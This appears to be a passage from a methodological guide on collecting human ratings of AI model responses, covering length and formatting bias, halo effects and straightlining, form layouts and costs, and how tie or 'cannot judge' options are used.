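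These shortcuts are all poor at finding a missing step. The program may run and the answer may be right even though a step is missing, and a random sample of the steps can't include one that was left out. An interactive display or a model-written critique may direct the rater to a gap, but Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance helped code reviewers find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they found.

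Asking a more specific question may help annotators find errors. When Park and colleagues asked an AI model whether the reasoning contained an error, it reported an error in 31% of the chains that had a missing step. Defining three types of error raised this to 79%, while false alarms stayed at 20%. Telling the model to look for missing steps raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. Park and colleagues did not test these questions on people, so a client should try the wording on both flawed and clean traces before adding it to a rating form.

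## Telling a preference for quality from reliance on length, fluency and formatting

A rater who picks the faulty leap-year response for its length and layout makes a mistake that a client can detect. For most real pairs, the client has no such check. A longer response often covers more, smooth prose is easier to follow, and headings help readers find things. When the longer response wins, the label is the same whether the rater read both and found it better or glanced at both and took length as a sign of quality.

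Always choosing the longer response can also look accurate. If the longer response is better in 70% of a client's pairs, a rater who does this is right 70% of the time without reading either response. The rater gets the other 30% wrong, and those are the pairs where the client most needs someone to read.

Researchers have used three methods to measure how much surface cues affect preferences. They count how often the response with the cue wins in existing data, adjust for the cue statistically, or change the cue in an experiment while trying to hold the content fixed.

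### Counting how often the longer response wins

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest recent count, by criterion, of how often annotators chose the longer response. Fifteen experienced annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. They chose a response or a tie on each of five criteria and wrote a reason for every choice. The responses averaged a little over 200 words. In the table, a tie counts as half a choice for each response, so 50% means that annotators favored neither the longer nor the shorter one.

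| Criterion | Longer response preferred, English | Longer response preferred, average of seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 60.9% | 67.8% |
| Relevance | 58.6% | 65.4% |
| Naturalness | 49.9% | 59.4% |
| Truthfulness | 50.1% | 57.2% |
| Safety | 49.7% | 51.0% |

Ties pull some of these figures toward 50%. Annotators rated 95% of all pairs equally safe, so the figures in the safety row could hardly be far from 50%. The published results imply that about 86% of English truthfulness judgments were also ties, but even among the rest, the longer response won only about half. English-language annotators therefore preferred longer responses overall without finding them more truthful. A rater who formed one impression from length and applied it to every criterion would have favored the longer response on truthfulness too. Some of the truthfulness ties may still come from annotators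 who didn't check the facts.

The annotators also had time to read. An English instruction and its two responses came to about 535 words, which takes a little over two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each comparison, perhaps four of them typing five reasons, and earned about $25 an hour. Lack of time therefore probably doesn't explain the preference for longer responses, at least in English.

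The preference for longer responses varied greatly between languages. In Hindi, annotators preferred the longer response on overall quality 86.7% of the time, compared with 58.4% in Spanish. Each language other than English had at most 20 instructions, and a single annotator labeled each pair before a reviewer checked it, so these differences may reflect particular prompts or people. Length and content also vary together in the data, as Mikhailov and colleagues caution, so the longer responses may have been better.

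In some datasets, length hardly matters. In PreferRead, the chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices published by Anthropic, and found that response length had only a weak effect on its own. The same was true of toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt, although combinations of these features did influence what a model learned from the choices. A client should therefore compare the lengths of chosen and rejected responses before assuming that raters favor length. A small average gap doesn't prove that raters ignore length, though, because some may favor long responses and others short ones.

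### Adjusting for length

A regression goes one step further than a count. The analyst adds a length term to the Bradley-Terry model described earlier:

P(a rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) + β × d)))

Here d is the natural logarithm of A's word count divided by B's, and β, estimated from the data, is the weight of length in annotators' choices. If β is 0.6 and A is twice as long as B, the extra term is 0.6 × 0.69, or about 0.42. Annotators would then choose the longer of two equally good responses about 60% of the time. The analyst can set d to zero to estimate which response would have won at equal length. In 2024, Arena's developers introduced an adjustment of this kind called style control, which also covers formatting.

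The result depends on how well r measures everything else that raters care about. On a leaderboard, r is usually one number for each model, an average over all its responses. If a model's longer responses are also its better ones because they contain more useful content, β includes some of the effect of quality, and the adjustment penalizes useful detail. The adjustment can also correct too little for length. If a model both writes at length and reasons well, r may include some of the raters' preference for length.

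Regression needs pairs in which length and quality disagree. Without enough of them, no formula can tell which of the two raters were following.

### Changing the cue and keeping the content

An experimenter can create those pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. For length, they told it to make the response longer but change nothing else. GPT-4o then shortened the longer version, and raters compared the two rewrites. They compared two rewrites because a model's first draft and an edited text might differ in other ways.

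Participants on Prolific judged 100 pairs for each of four features. Three people judged each pair and could choose a tie. The percentages below are the share of pairs in which the majority preferred the exaggerated version.

| Feature added | Majority preferred it |
|---|---|
| List-like structure | about 90% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% |
| Extra length | 33.7% |
| Technical jargon | 20.9% |

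People mostly rejected padding. This finding rests on 89 pairs with a clear majority, so its margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. Individual raters were evidently unsure, since the published agreement rate implies that all three gave the same answer on only about 16% of those pairs. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would all agree on 25%, although the option of a tie makes unanimity harder. Raters agreed much more about structure, where about 42% of pairs were unanimous.

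The instructions may explain the strong result for structure. They asked participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses," which may well have led them to give formatting more weight. The study also required a detailed justification and limited each person to three judgments, so participants had more reason to read and less chance to get tired than an annotator on their fiftieth pair of the day.

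Counting how often responses with jargon win can mislead about whether people prefer jargon. In the experiment, people chose the plain version over the one with added jargon about four times out of five. But in 2,500 examples from an existing collection of preference data, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none, which alone would suggest a slight preference for jargon. One likely reason for the difference is that jargon comes with expertise in ordinary data, while the experiment's rewrite added jargon without expertise. The questions also differed between the two sources, which may account for part of the gap.

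Fluency is harder to test in this way because it is difficult to make a text less smooth without also making it less clear, and a careful reader should reward clarity. The jargon experiment comes closest, and it suggests that people reading short answers to everyday questions don't mistake technical language for quality. It doesn't cover prose that is smooth, confident and wrong. The finding that crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in assertive responses is more relevant to such prose.

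### JudgmentBench

None of the evidence so far involves long professional documents. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge model outputs on 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, such as summarizing a credit agreement or planning a client interview.

To set a standard of quality that didn't depend on either way of rating, the study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write outputs at three levels. The prompt set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, to "excellent," "good" or "intermediate." A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences between levels resembled those in the work of junior lawyers. The model wrote 50 versions at each level of each task so that no result would depend on a single unusually good draft.

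For each task, each lawyer received three outputs, one at each level. The lawyer either scored all three on a rubric, which lists points the answer should contain and deductions for faults, or compared them in three pairs. The two methods alternated from task to task.

| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, judgments pooled by task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
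| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the lawyers' combined verdict put the three levels in the intended order on every task, and 0 means no relationship. Choices produced a much higher correlation and took well under half the time.

Pooling explains why the two rows on accuracy differ. The study has about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If every choice is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Individual lawyers were wrong in a third of comparisons, but their errors mostly canceled out. However, pooling strengthens any tendency that raters share, so it would preserve a preference for long documents as well as an ability to recognize quality.

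The longer output was the one intended to be better in 99.3% of comparisons, and the excellent version was typically twice as long as the intermediate one. Always choosing the longer output would have matched the intended ranking more often than any lawyer in the study did. A regression on the original choices would have had almost no pairs from which to separate the effect of length from that of intended quality.

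Yang and colleagues tested how well surface features predicted the lawyers' choices, using word count, sentence and word length, two readability formulas and the numbers of headings and list items. On tasks held out from the analysis, the predictions scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Always predicting the longer output would have done about as well, so formatting and readability seem to have added little predictive value beyond length.

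### Making the weaker answer longer

To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs. The excellent output in each pair stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the target for the rewrite was 1,400 words.

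The excellent output won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change and 43.7% after it, a fall of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). The lawyers now slightly preferred the model's lower-standard output.

The appendix divides the original advantage into two parts. L is the part associated with length, and Q is everything else. The excellent output first had length on its side and then had length against it, so in percentage points

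win rate before = 50 + Q + L

win rate after = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first and halving the result gives L:

L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3

Averaging the two win rates and subtracting 50 gives Q:

Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0

Length accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points of the original advantage over chance, or about 66%. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 12 lawyers. Its confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94% and doesn't adjust for several judgments coming from the same task.

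The calculation assumes that extra length helps the weaker output exactly as much as it helped the stronger one, and that rewriting changed only length. Yang and colleagues warn against reading L as pure bias, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have altered its quality.

Suppose the rewrite improved the weaker output's quality enough to win it ten percentage points more of the choices. Without that improvement, the excellent output would have won 53.7% the second time, so L would be 8.3, Q would be 12.0, and length's share would fall to 41%. If the rewrite instead added only padding, which lost the weaker output ten points, length's share would rise to 90%. A control group could have narrowed this range by judging weaker outputs that the model had rewritten at their original length.

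The decomposition also appears to narrow the gap between choices and rubrics. Under the symmetric model, the excellent output would win 57.0% of choices between outputs of equal length, slightly above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The comparison is rough because every rewritten pair included an excellent output, so the two figures cover different sets of pairs. But much of the apparent advantage of choices over rubrics may come from the lawyers' response to length. A client who reads only the headline correlation could easily replace a slow rubric with a quick choice that measures word count instead of quality.

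### What 1.92 minutes allows

At 240 words a minute, a lawyer can read about 460 words in 1.92 minutes. In half of the original comparisons, the two outputs differed in length by roughly 600 words or more, so reading the extra text alone would have taken more than 1.92 minutes.

The paper reports differences and ratios in length, which are enough to estimate the lengths themselves. If a typical intermediate output has x words, a good one has about 1.41x and an excellent one about 1.99x. The middle-sized gap, between good and excellent, is 0.58x. Setting it equal to the median gap of 596 words makes x about 1,000, so typical outputs would run to around 1,000, 1,450 and 2,050 words. Reading a pair would take 10 to 15 minutes, not counting the source documents, some of which were over 100 pages long.

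The three comparisons used the same three outputs, so the lawyers didn't have to read each pair from scratch. The first comparison included two new outputs, the second included one and the third included none. But only a third of all comparisons were third comparisons, and half of all comparisons took less than 1.92 minutes, so at least a quarter of the comparisons with new text were that quick. Some of those may have involved unusually short outputs, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

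The instructions allowed the lawyers up to 20 minutes for each judgment, and none of them earned more by finishing sooner, since those from law firms were volunteers and the others received an hourly rate, typically $100 to $150. An experienced lawyer may also know which clause decides the matter and go straight to it. Quick choices are evidence of incomplete reading, but they don't show whether the lawyers read enough to judge well.

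### Is the cue a shortcut?

A cue such as length or formatting can influence a choice for a good reason. Completeness was one of the six qualities in the prompt, and a more complete output takes more words. The prompt also instructed the model to be concise and avoid padding at every quality level, yet the excellent outputs were twice as long as the intermediate ones, which suggests that they contained more substance. A client preparing for a negotiation may rightly prefer the fuller memo. A checklist is also easier to use in a table than in a paragraph, so it is reasonable to prefer the table.

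The results on padding support this view. Participants in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly preferred the unpadded versions to the padded ones, which suggests that people don't simply like more text. The English results in PRIMEAPE also suggest that raters can like a longer response better without judging it more truthful.

The rubric scores are evidence on the other side. Lawyers wrote the rubrics to list what a good answer should contain, and in a sample of five, most items concerned the six qualities in the prompt, especially completeness. When lawyers scored the outputs point by point, the excellent and intermediate versions received the same score on about 75% of criteria. The excellent version did better on 14.1% and worse on 10.5%, so its thousand extra words added very little that the lawyers had listed. Either the rubrics were too coarse to capture the improvement, or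 much of the extra text was the kind that impresses readers who don't examine it closely. Yang and colleagues lean toward the first explanation, arguing that experienced lawyers recognize qualities, such as persuasive force, that they find hard to list.

Padding may also be easier to spot in a short text. Someone comparing two answers to a one-sentence question can see that the longer one repeats itself. A lawyer with two minutes to judge 3,500 words can't see this, and may reasonably guess that the longer memo is more thorough. If so, the two experiments don't conflict, and the results on short answers are weak evidence of how raters judge long ones.

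Both explanations can be true of the same person, who may like detail and also use length to guess how much detail there is.

### A test that separates the two

According to satisficing theory, raters who use length as a substitute for careful reading should rely on it more when there is more to read, and less when they have more time and a reason to be accurate. If raters instead value what the extra words contain, more time should preserve or strengthen their preference for longer outputs, since they will see more of the detail they like.

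A client can run the length inversion with two groups of annotators. One group judges the pairs with the usual time and pay. The other must spend enough time to read everything and earns a bonus for agreeing with a panel of experts who have checked the outputs closely. The client then calculates L and Q for each group. In the figures below, the first row roughly follows the lawyers' results and the rest are invented.

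| Condition and explanation | Better output wins when longer | Better output wins when shorter | L | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time and pay | 70% | 44% | 13 | 7 |
| More time and a bonus, if length was a shortcut | 72% | 62% | 5 | 17 |
| More time and a bonus, if raters value length | 78% | 52% | 13 | 15 |

Q rises in both of the lower rows because careful reading should reveal more about quality whether or not the rater prefers longer outputs, so only the change in L distinguishes the explanations. If the experts who decide the bonus favor length, the bonus will lead raters to favor it too. Using pairs with planted errors avoids this problem.

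The client can also run the test by varying the reading burden, comparing L for pairs of 300-word outputs with L for pairs of 1,500-word outputs while keeping the ratio between the longer and shorter output the same. This version works less well for formatting, because headings are more useful in long documents and even careful readers should give them more weight there. For headings and lists, the client should rely on the comparison of time and incentives.

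The test needs more data than the lawyers provided. Suppose the client looks only at pairs in which the weaker output is longer, and wants to detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of raters who choose that output. The formula from the section on planted errors shows that this requires about 390 independent judgments in each group, but the whole length inversion has only 300.

None of these studies varied time or incentives, but Yang and colleagues did compare the faster and slower halves of the lawyers' work. The choices matched the intended order 64.9% of the time in the faster half and 70.8% in the slower half. Since the intended winner was nearly always the longer output, choices in the slower half favored the longer output more often. If the lawyers had simply been choosing the longer output to save time, the faster half should have favored it more. But nobody assigned the lawyers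 to work fast or slow, and in the original pairs, more careful reading and more attention to length would both raise the match rate.

The size of the length gap didn't matter much either. The longer output won about 64% of comparisons when the gap was smallest and about 66% when it was largest, with no clear trend in between. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have noticed which output was longer without responding to how much longer it was.

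A stronger hint is that lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the intended winner 74.3% of the time, while those with twenty years or more did so 55.7% of the time. Krosnick's theory predicts less satisficing among people with more ability, so the senior lawyers may have been less willing to take length for quality. But there were only seven of them, and they may also just prefer short memos, as senior people who read many memos often do. Repeating the length inversion with junior and senior lawyers would help separate these explanations, because L would be negative among the senior lawyers if they prefer brevity and near zero if they are indifferent to length.

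## Collecting several ratings per response

Many rating forms have separate scales for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and safety, so that the client can learn where a response is weak as well as whether raters liked it. A rater who gives the same score on every scale defeats that purpose. This is called straightlining, and it is the extreme case of non-differentiation.

Many respondents to the 1980 survey on desirable qualities in a child gave most of the qualities the same rating. A tenth gave all thirteen the same rating. Krosnick and Alwin report that another 11% did so for all but one or two qualities, and that 42% in total did so for at least nine.

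Flat rows also distort the relationships between attributes. If one rater gives 5s throughout and another gives 3s, accuracy and clarity will rise and fall together in the data even though neither rater judged them separately. Earlier studies asked people to rank the child qualities and found that those who valued conformity more valued self-direction much less. In the ratings, the correlation between the two was only −0.12, but it strengthened to −0.47 when Krosnick and Alwin left out everyone who gave the same rating to eight or more qualities. Selection may explain part of that change, since people who spread their scores widely have to rate some things low when they rate others high. A client should therefore calculate correlations between attributes both with and without the flat rows.

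### Measuring flat rows

The usual measure is intra-individual response variability, the standard deviation within one rater's row of scores. For k attributes with scores x₁ to xₖ and a row average of x̄, it is

s = √[Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² / (k − 1)]

The average difference between pairs of ratings is easier to interpret:

D = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs) / [k(k − 1)/2]

A D of 1 means that two scores picked from the row differ by one point on average. Krosnick and Alwin also used the probability of differentiation, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of the row's scores at each scale point. It depends on how many different scores the rater used and how evenly, but not on how far apart the scores are.

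In this invented example, four raters score the faulty leap-year response, which explains the rule clearly but contains code that fails for 1900.

| Rater | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Safety | s | D | 1 − Σp² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1.30 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
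| Dev | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 0.48 |

One row in four has identical ratings throughout. The share of such rows is easy to calculate for each rater over a whole project, but it misses Ben, whose ratings differ from Ana's by a single click. Ben's pattern shows up in the standard deviation, but that measure is highest for Dev, who used only the two ends of the scale. Krosnick and Alwin noticed this weakness, and Carla ranks above Dev in the last column.

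None of these measures detects random clicking. Someone who picks at random on five five-point scales gives the same rating on all five only about once in 625 forms, and their ratings have a typical standard deviation of about 1.4, slightly above Carla's. Low variability is a sign of one kind of careless rating, but careless annotators can also have high variability.

The calculation should use the scores as raters clicked them. Suppose the accuracy question asked how inaccurate the response was, and Ana clicked 4 there too. Reversing that scale before the analysis changes her 4 to a 2 and raises her standard deviation from 0 to 0.89, which hides the straightlining.

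### Low effort, halo or an even response

Ana may have clicked down the column without thinking. Or she may have read the response, liked the explanation, and let that impression raise her score for the code. Psychologists call this second error a halo effect, a term that dates to Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. Low effort makes it more likely, because a rater who reads once and quickly forms only one impression, but careful raters show the effect too. The response may also deserve the same score on everything. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026), human ratings of safety averaged 4.89 out of 5. If raters gave whole numbers, at least 89% of the safety ratings were 5s. Ratings of interpretation averaged 4.85, so many rows must have had the same score in both columns.

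Other raters' scores for the same response help rule out the last explanation. If most people's rows for the leap-year response look like Carla's, the response did not cause Ana's flat row. One form is weak evidence, so the client should subtract the other raters' average variability from Ana's for each response she judged, then average the differences.

Low effort and halo effects produce different patterns when a rater gives each response the same score on every scale. A rater who gives straight 4s to good and bad responses alike provides no information about which are better. If a rater gives straight 2s to poor responses and straight 5s to good ones, in line with other raters, they have probably read enough to form an overall view.

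Comparing raters can't reveal a halo effect they all share, for instance because neat headings impressed everyone. The client then needs responses with known strengths and weaknesses. For the leap-year question, a client could write four versions that combine correct or faulty code with a clear or muddled explanation, and show each rater only one. The figures below are invented average scores for accuracy.

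| | Clear explanation | Muddled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Faulty code | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Correcting the code raises the accuracy score by an average of 1.6 points. Clarifying the explanation raises the score by 0.8 without making the response more accurate, and that 0.8 is the halo effect. If neither change had affected the scores, low effort would be the likelier explanation, provided the raters could read code. A muddled explanation can also make a careful rater less sure that the code is right, so the client should ask raters why they lowered the accuracy score.

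Raters can separate attributes when the contrast is obvious. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes seven people comparing a cautious response with a short, blunt one. All seven found the first more qualified and the second more direct, yet they split two to five on which was better overall. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight raters score three pairs of responses that were similar in form but not in meaning. The pairs scored between 3.6 and 4.1 out of 5 for similarity of form, and between 1.8 and 2.5 for similarity of meaning. The overall similarity scores the raters had given a day earlier were slightly higher than those for ordinary low-similarity pairs, even though these three pairs were less alike in meaning. Form may therefore have influenced the overall impression without distorting the separate scores. However, three pairs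 is a very small sample, and judging similarity is a different task from judging quality.

### Halo in recent ratings of AI

Several studies since 2025 have found that scores for different attributes rise and fall together. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), 124 crowdworkers rated conversations about movie recommendations on 18 attributes. The conversations were between two people and stood in for conversations between a person and an AI system. Thirteen attributes fell into three tightly correlated clusters, one of which combined satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase. Each worker judged ten conversations in a median of 23 minutes, which is less than eight seconds per rating, including reading time.

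Some of the correlation that Müller and colleagues attribute to a strong halo effect is probably real, because someone who understands a request is also more likely to recommend a suitable movie. The five attributes outside the clusters are not clear evidence that raters could tell them apart, either. The average rating of humanness had a reliability of 0.41, compared with 0.69 for satisfaction. Even if both scales measured exactly the same thing, independent errors would limit their correlation to about √(0.41 × 0.69), or 0.53. Humanness may therefore look distinct partly because raters didn't agree on it.

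*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a panel's scores for ten products. Scores on the nine dimensions were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.98, where 1 is the maximum), which the paper attributes to the overall impression left by product demonstrations. That is plausible, but with only ten products, a few that really were better on every dimension could produce a similar alpha.

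*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) uses a method from educational testing that tries to remove real correlation between attributes before measuring halo. A statistical model predicts each score from the essay's quality, the attribute's difficulty and the rater's severity. If a rater's errors are still correlated across attributes, that is a sign of halo. This remaining correlation depends heavily on which raters the model includes. For the same trained human raters, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included AI judges. A client can therefore use this method to compare raters within one project, but not to compare them with a published figure.

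Raters differentiated considerably between attributes in some datasets of model responses. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a predecessor of the Nvidia dataset described at the beginning, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and only 0.06 with verbosity. Widespread straightlining would have pushed all three figures up. The comparison is weaker evidence about halo effects, because raters need not think of verbosity as good or bad. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was lower in the original *HelpSteer* (2023), at 0.85, but even 0.94 may be mostly justified because a wrong answer is rarely helpful.

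In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people chat with two models at once and choose a winner on four dimensions and overall. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety but only 10% of the time overall, so they can't simply have given the same answer to every question. Model rankings also varied by dimension, with Grok 3 second for reasoning and eighth for communication style. But with so many participants, a discerning minority could produce these differences while most people relied on one impression.

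As described earlier, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors when responses were worded assertively. This may be the best evidence of a halo effect in judgments of model responses, though the versions differed in more than tone.

### One screen or several

A client can try to keep one judgment from affecting another by putting them on separate screens. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023) tested this in the tweet-labeling experiment described earlier, where 917 American annotators judged 3,000 tweets. Each annotator used one of five layouts, and the researchers collected three judgments of every tweet in each layout. They then trained a separate set of BERT models, which are small language models, on the labels from each layout. The last two columns show balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it.

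| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
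| Offensive for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

For offensive language, the models trained on one-screen labels were two to three percentage points less accurate than the others. For hate speech, separate screens did not consistently improve accuracy, and one of the two-screen layouts produced the least accurate models.

The test labels came from all five layouts, so four-fifths of them came from separate screens. Models did no better when the researchers tested them on labels from their own layout, which suggests that this mix did not put the one-screen models at a disadvantage.

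Kern and colleagues could not tell why annotators applied fewer labels when both options were on one screen. Annotators may have satisficed by ticking one box and moving on, especially as hate speech was listed first. Seeing both options together may also have led them to treat hateful and offensive as alternatives. Reversing the order of the boxes would have helped separate these explanations, and the researchers regret leaving that condition out. When annotators went through all the tweets twice, once for each label, they applied each label less often if it came second, possibly because they were tired or bored. The researchers suggest using a mixture of the five layouts and don't recommend any one over the others.

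Ticking a box for a tweet is very different from rating a long response on a five-point scale. In a task closer to rating long responses, Ito and Kashima (2024) had crowdworkers score restaurant reviews and personal profiles on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality, either one criterion per task or all five together (*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*). When workers rated all five together, the variance between a worker's scores for the same text fell from 0.54 to 0.34 for reviews and from 0.56 to 0.40 for profiles. The average score hardly changed.

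Ito and Kashima attribute the drop to halo and treat the separate ratings as less biased. But workers in the separate condition scored different criteria on different days, and any change in their mood or standards would have added to the variance. Some of the variation lost on the combined form may therefore have been noise. Workers on the combined form also gave more 3s and 4s overall. The experiment shows that a combined form reduces variation within rows, but not how much of the lost variation reflected real differences between criteria.

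### What each design costs

Separate passes cost much more for long responses than for tweets, because every new rater has to read the text. The figures below are based on a 600-word response, ten seconds per score, and the same reading speed, typing speed and hourly pay as the earlier reading budget.

| Design | Rater time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two attributes on one form | 2.8 minutes | $0.71 |
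| Five attributes on one form | 3.3 minutes | $0.83 |
| Five attributes, each with 30 words of justification | 7.1 minutes | $1.77 |
| Five raters, one attribute each | 13.3 minutes | $3.33 |
| Two responses compared on five attributes | 5.8 minutes | $1.46 |

Dropping three attributes saves only 12 cents, so a better reason to do it is that raters may attend more closely to two questions than to five. Müller and colleagues recommend a small core of reliable attributes, such as satisfaction and usefulness. At a correlation of 0.94, correctness and helpfulness share about 89% of their variance, so most clients could manage with one of them. But the remaining 11% may come partly from the responses a client most wants to find, such as a correct answer to the wrong question. A single overall score can also still depend on the headings, so a shorter form doesn't remove a halo effect and makes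 it harder to see.

Assigning each attribute to a different rater separates the judgments most completely, but it costs four times as much as a single form. Having one person make five passes is unlikely to work as well, because she will remember her first impression and probably won't read the response five times. In Sunkavalli's tests, scoring each attribute in a separate call roughly halved the median halo of AI judges, from 0.31 to 0.16, but unlike a human rater, a model starts each new call with no memory of the last. A cheaper compromise is to separate only the judgments that matter most. Hosking and colleagues had one group mark specific errors and a different group rate overall quality, so no one's general opinion of a response could affect their own error report.

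Reversing a scale can help detect careless raters without adding reading time. If one question asks how clear the response is and another asks how many errors it contains, a rater who answers 4 to both is describing a clear response full of errors. The leap-year response fits that description, so one row like this does not show that the rater was careless, but a rater who produces such rows all day is probably not reading the questions. Careful raters sometimes miss the reversal, though, and record the opposite of what they mean. Labeling every point in words ("no errors," "one minor error") reduces that risk and gives each scale its own set of answers, which makes it harder to click down a column.

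Written justifications more than double the cost of the form, and it is unclear how much they improve raters' attention. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify raters' reasons and found that only 5.9% mentioned style, which the paper takes as a sign that its guidelines kept raters focused on substance. But people may leave out reasons they were unaware of or would rather not admit. The format also affects what they write. Wang and colleagues limited the explanation of each preference to one or two sentences, and the average length was 215 characters, compared with 483 in the earlier dataset, which had no such limit. The share that mentioned length or detail was also lower, at 31% compared with 47%, so a client's count of reasons partly depends on how much raters write.

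Requiring raters to justify only negative ratings can backfire, as follow-up questions can in surveys. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found that annotators corrected fewer errors in labels presented as AI-generated when they had to supply the right value. It is safer to require the same kind of evidence for every score, such as a copied sentence or line of code that the rater checked.

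Ranking prevents straightlining by making identical answers impossible. Krosnick and Alwin thought it might be the better way to measure values, but warned that people can satisfice on rankings too. If raters ranked the attributes of one response, a client would learn that its clarity exceeds its accuracy, but not whether either is any good, and raters would have to rank one attribute above another even when the two were equal. Ranking two responses on each attribute is more useful, though a rater influenced by the halo effect can still prefer the same response on all five.

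Comparing responses doesn't make raters agree more, either. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 annotators score responses one at a time and compare them in pairs. Agreement was similar for both methods, with weighted kappas of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. The preference implied by an annotator's own scores matched their direct choice only 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer. A client who switches from scores to comparisons may therefore get rid of the flat rows but also change what the labels measure.

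## Deciding whether to offer a tie or "cannot judge" option

A rater who compares two responses may not find either one better, and the form needs a way to record that. Many forms have a single button for it, usually labeled "tie." Raters can have at least four sincere reasons to click it, shown here with answers to the leap-year question.

| Sincere answer | Example | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|
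| Equally good | Both functions work and both explanations are right | A user could take either |
| Equally bad | Both functions fail for 1900 | Neither should reach a user |
| No preference | One has tidier code, the other a livelier explanation, and the rater doesn't mind which they get | The differences don't matter to this rater |
| Unable to judge | The rater can't read Python | Nothing about the responses |

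A Bradley-Terry model uses only comparisons, so it treats "equally good" and "equally bad" as the same result, but a developer deciding whether to release a language model needs to know which one the rater meant. "No preference" describes the rater, and another rater might strongly prefer the response with tidier code. "Unable to judge" is missing data, and recording it as a tie counts the two responses as equal when the rater couldn't tell whether they were.

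A satisficer can use any of these answers to finish early. A tie is probably the safest choice, because it is hard to prove wrong, while "cannot judge" may lead the client to question the rater's qualifications.

Votes on Arena, which has had separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad" since April 2023, show why a client should keep the two options apart. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. A single merged button would have made the models in each pair seem to be growing more alike, even though the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change in 2024.

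Chen and colleagues conclude that voters became harder to please as better models appeared. They argue that inattentive voters would have pushed the stronger model's share toward one half. That doesn't rule out satisficing, because someone who clicks "both are bad" just to finish doesn't vote for either model, so the share doesn't change. But two other results make satisficing less likely. Ties did not increase, although they are just as easy to click, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, before voting could have tired them.

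### The dispute over "no opinion"

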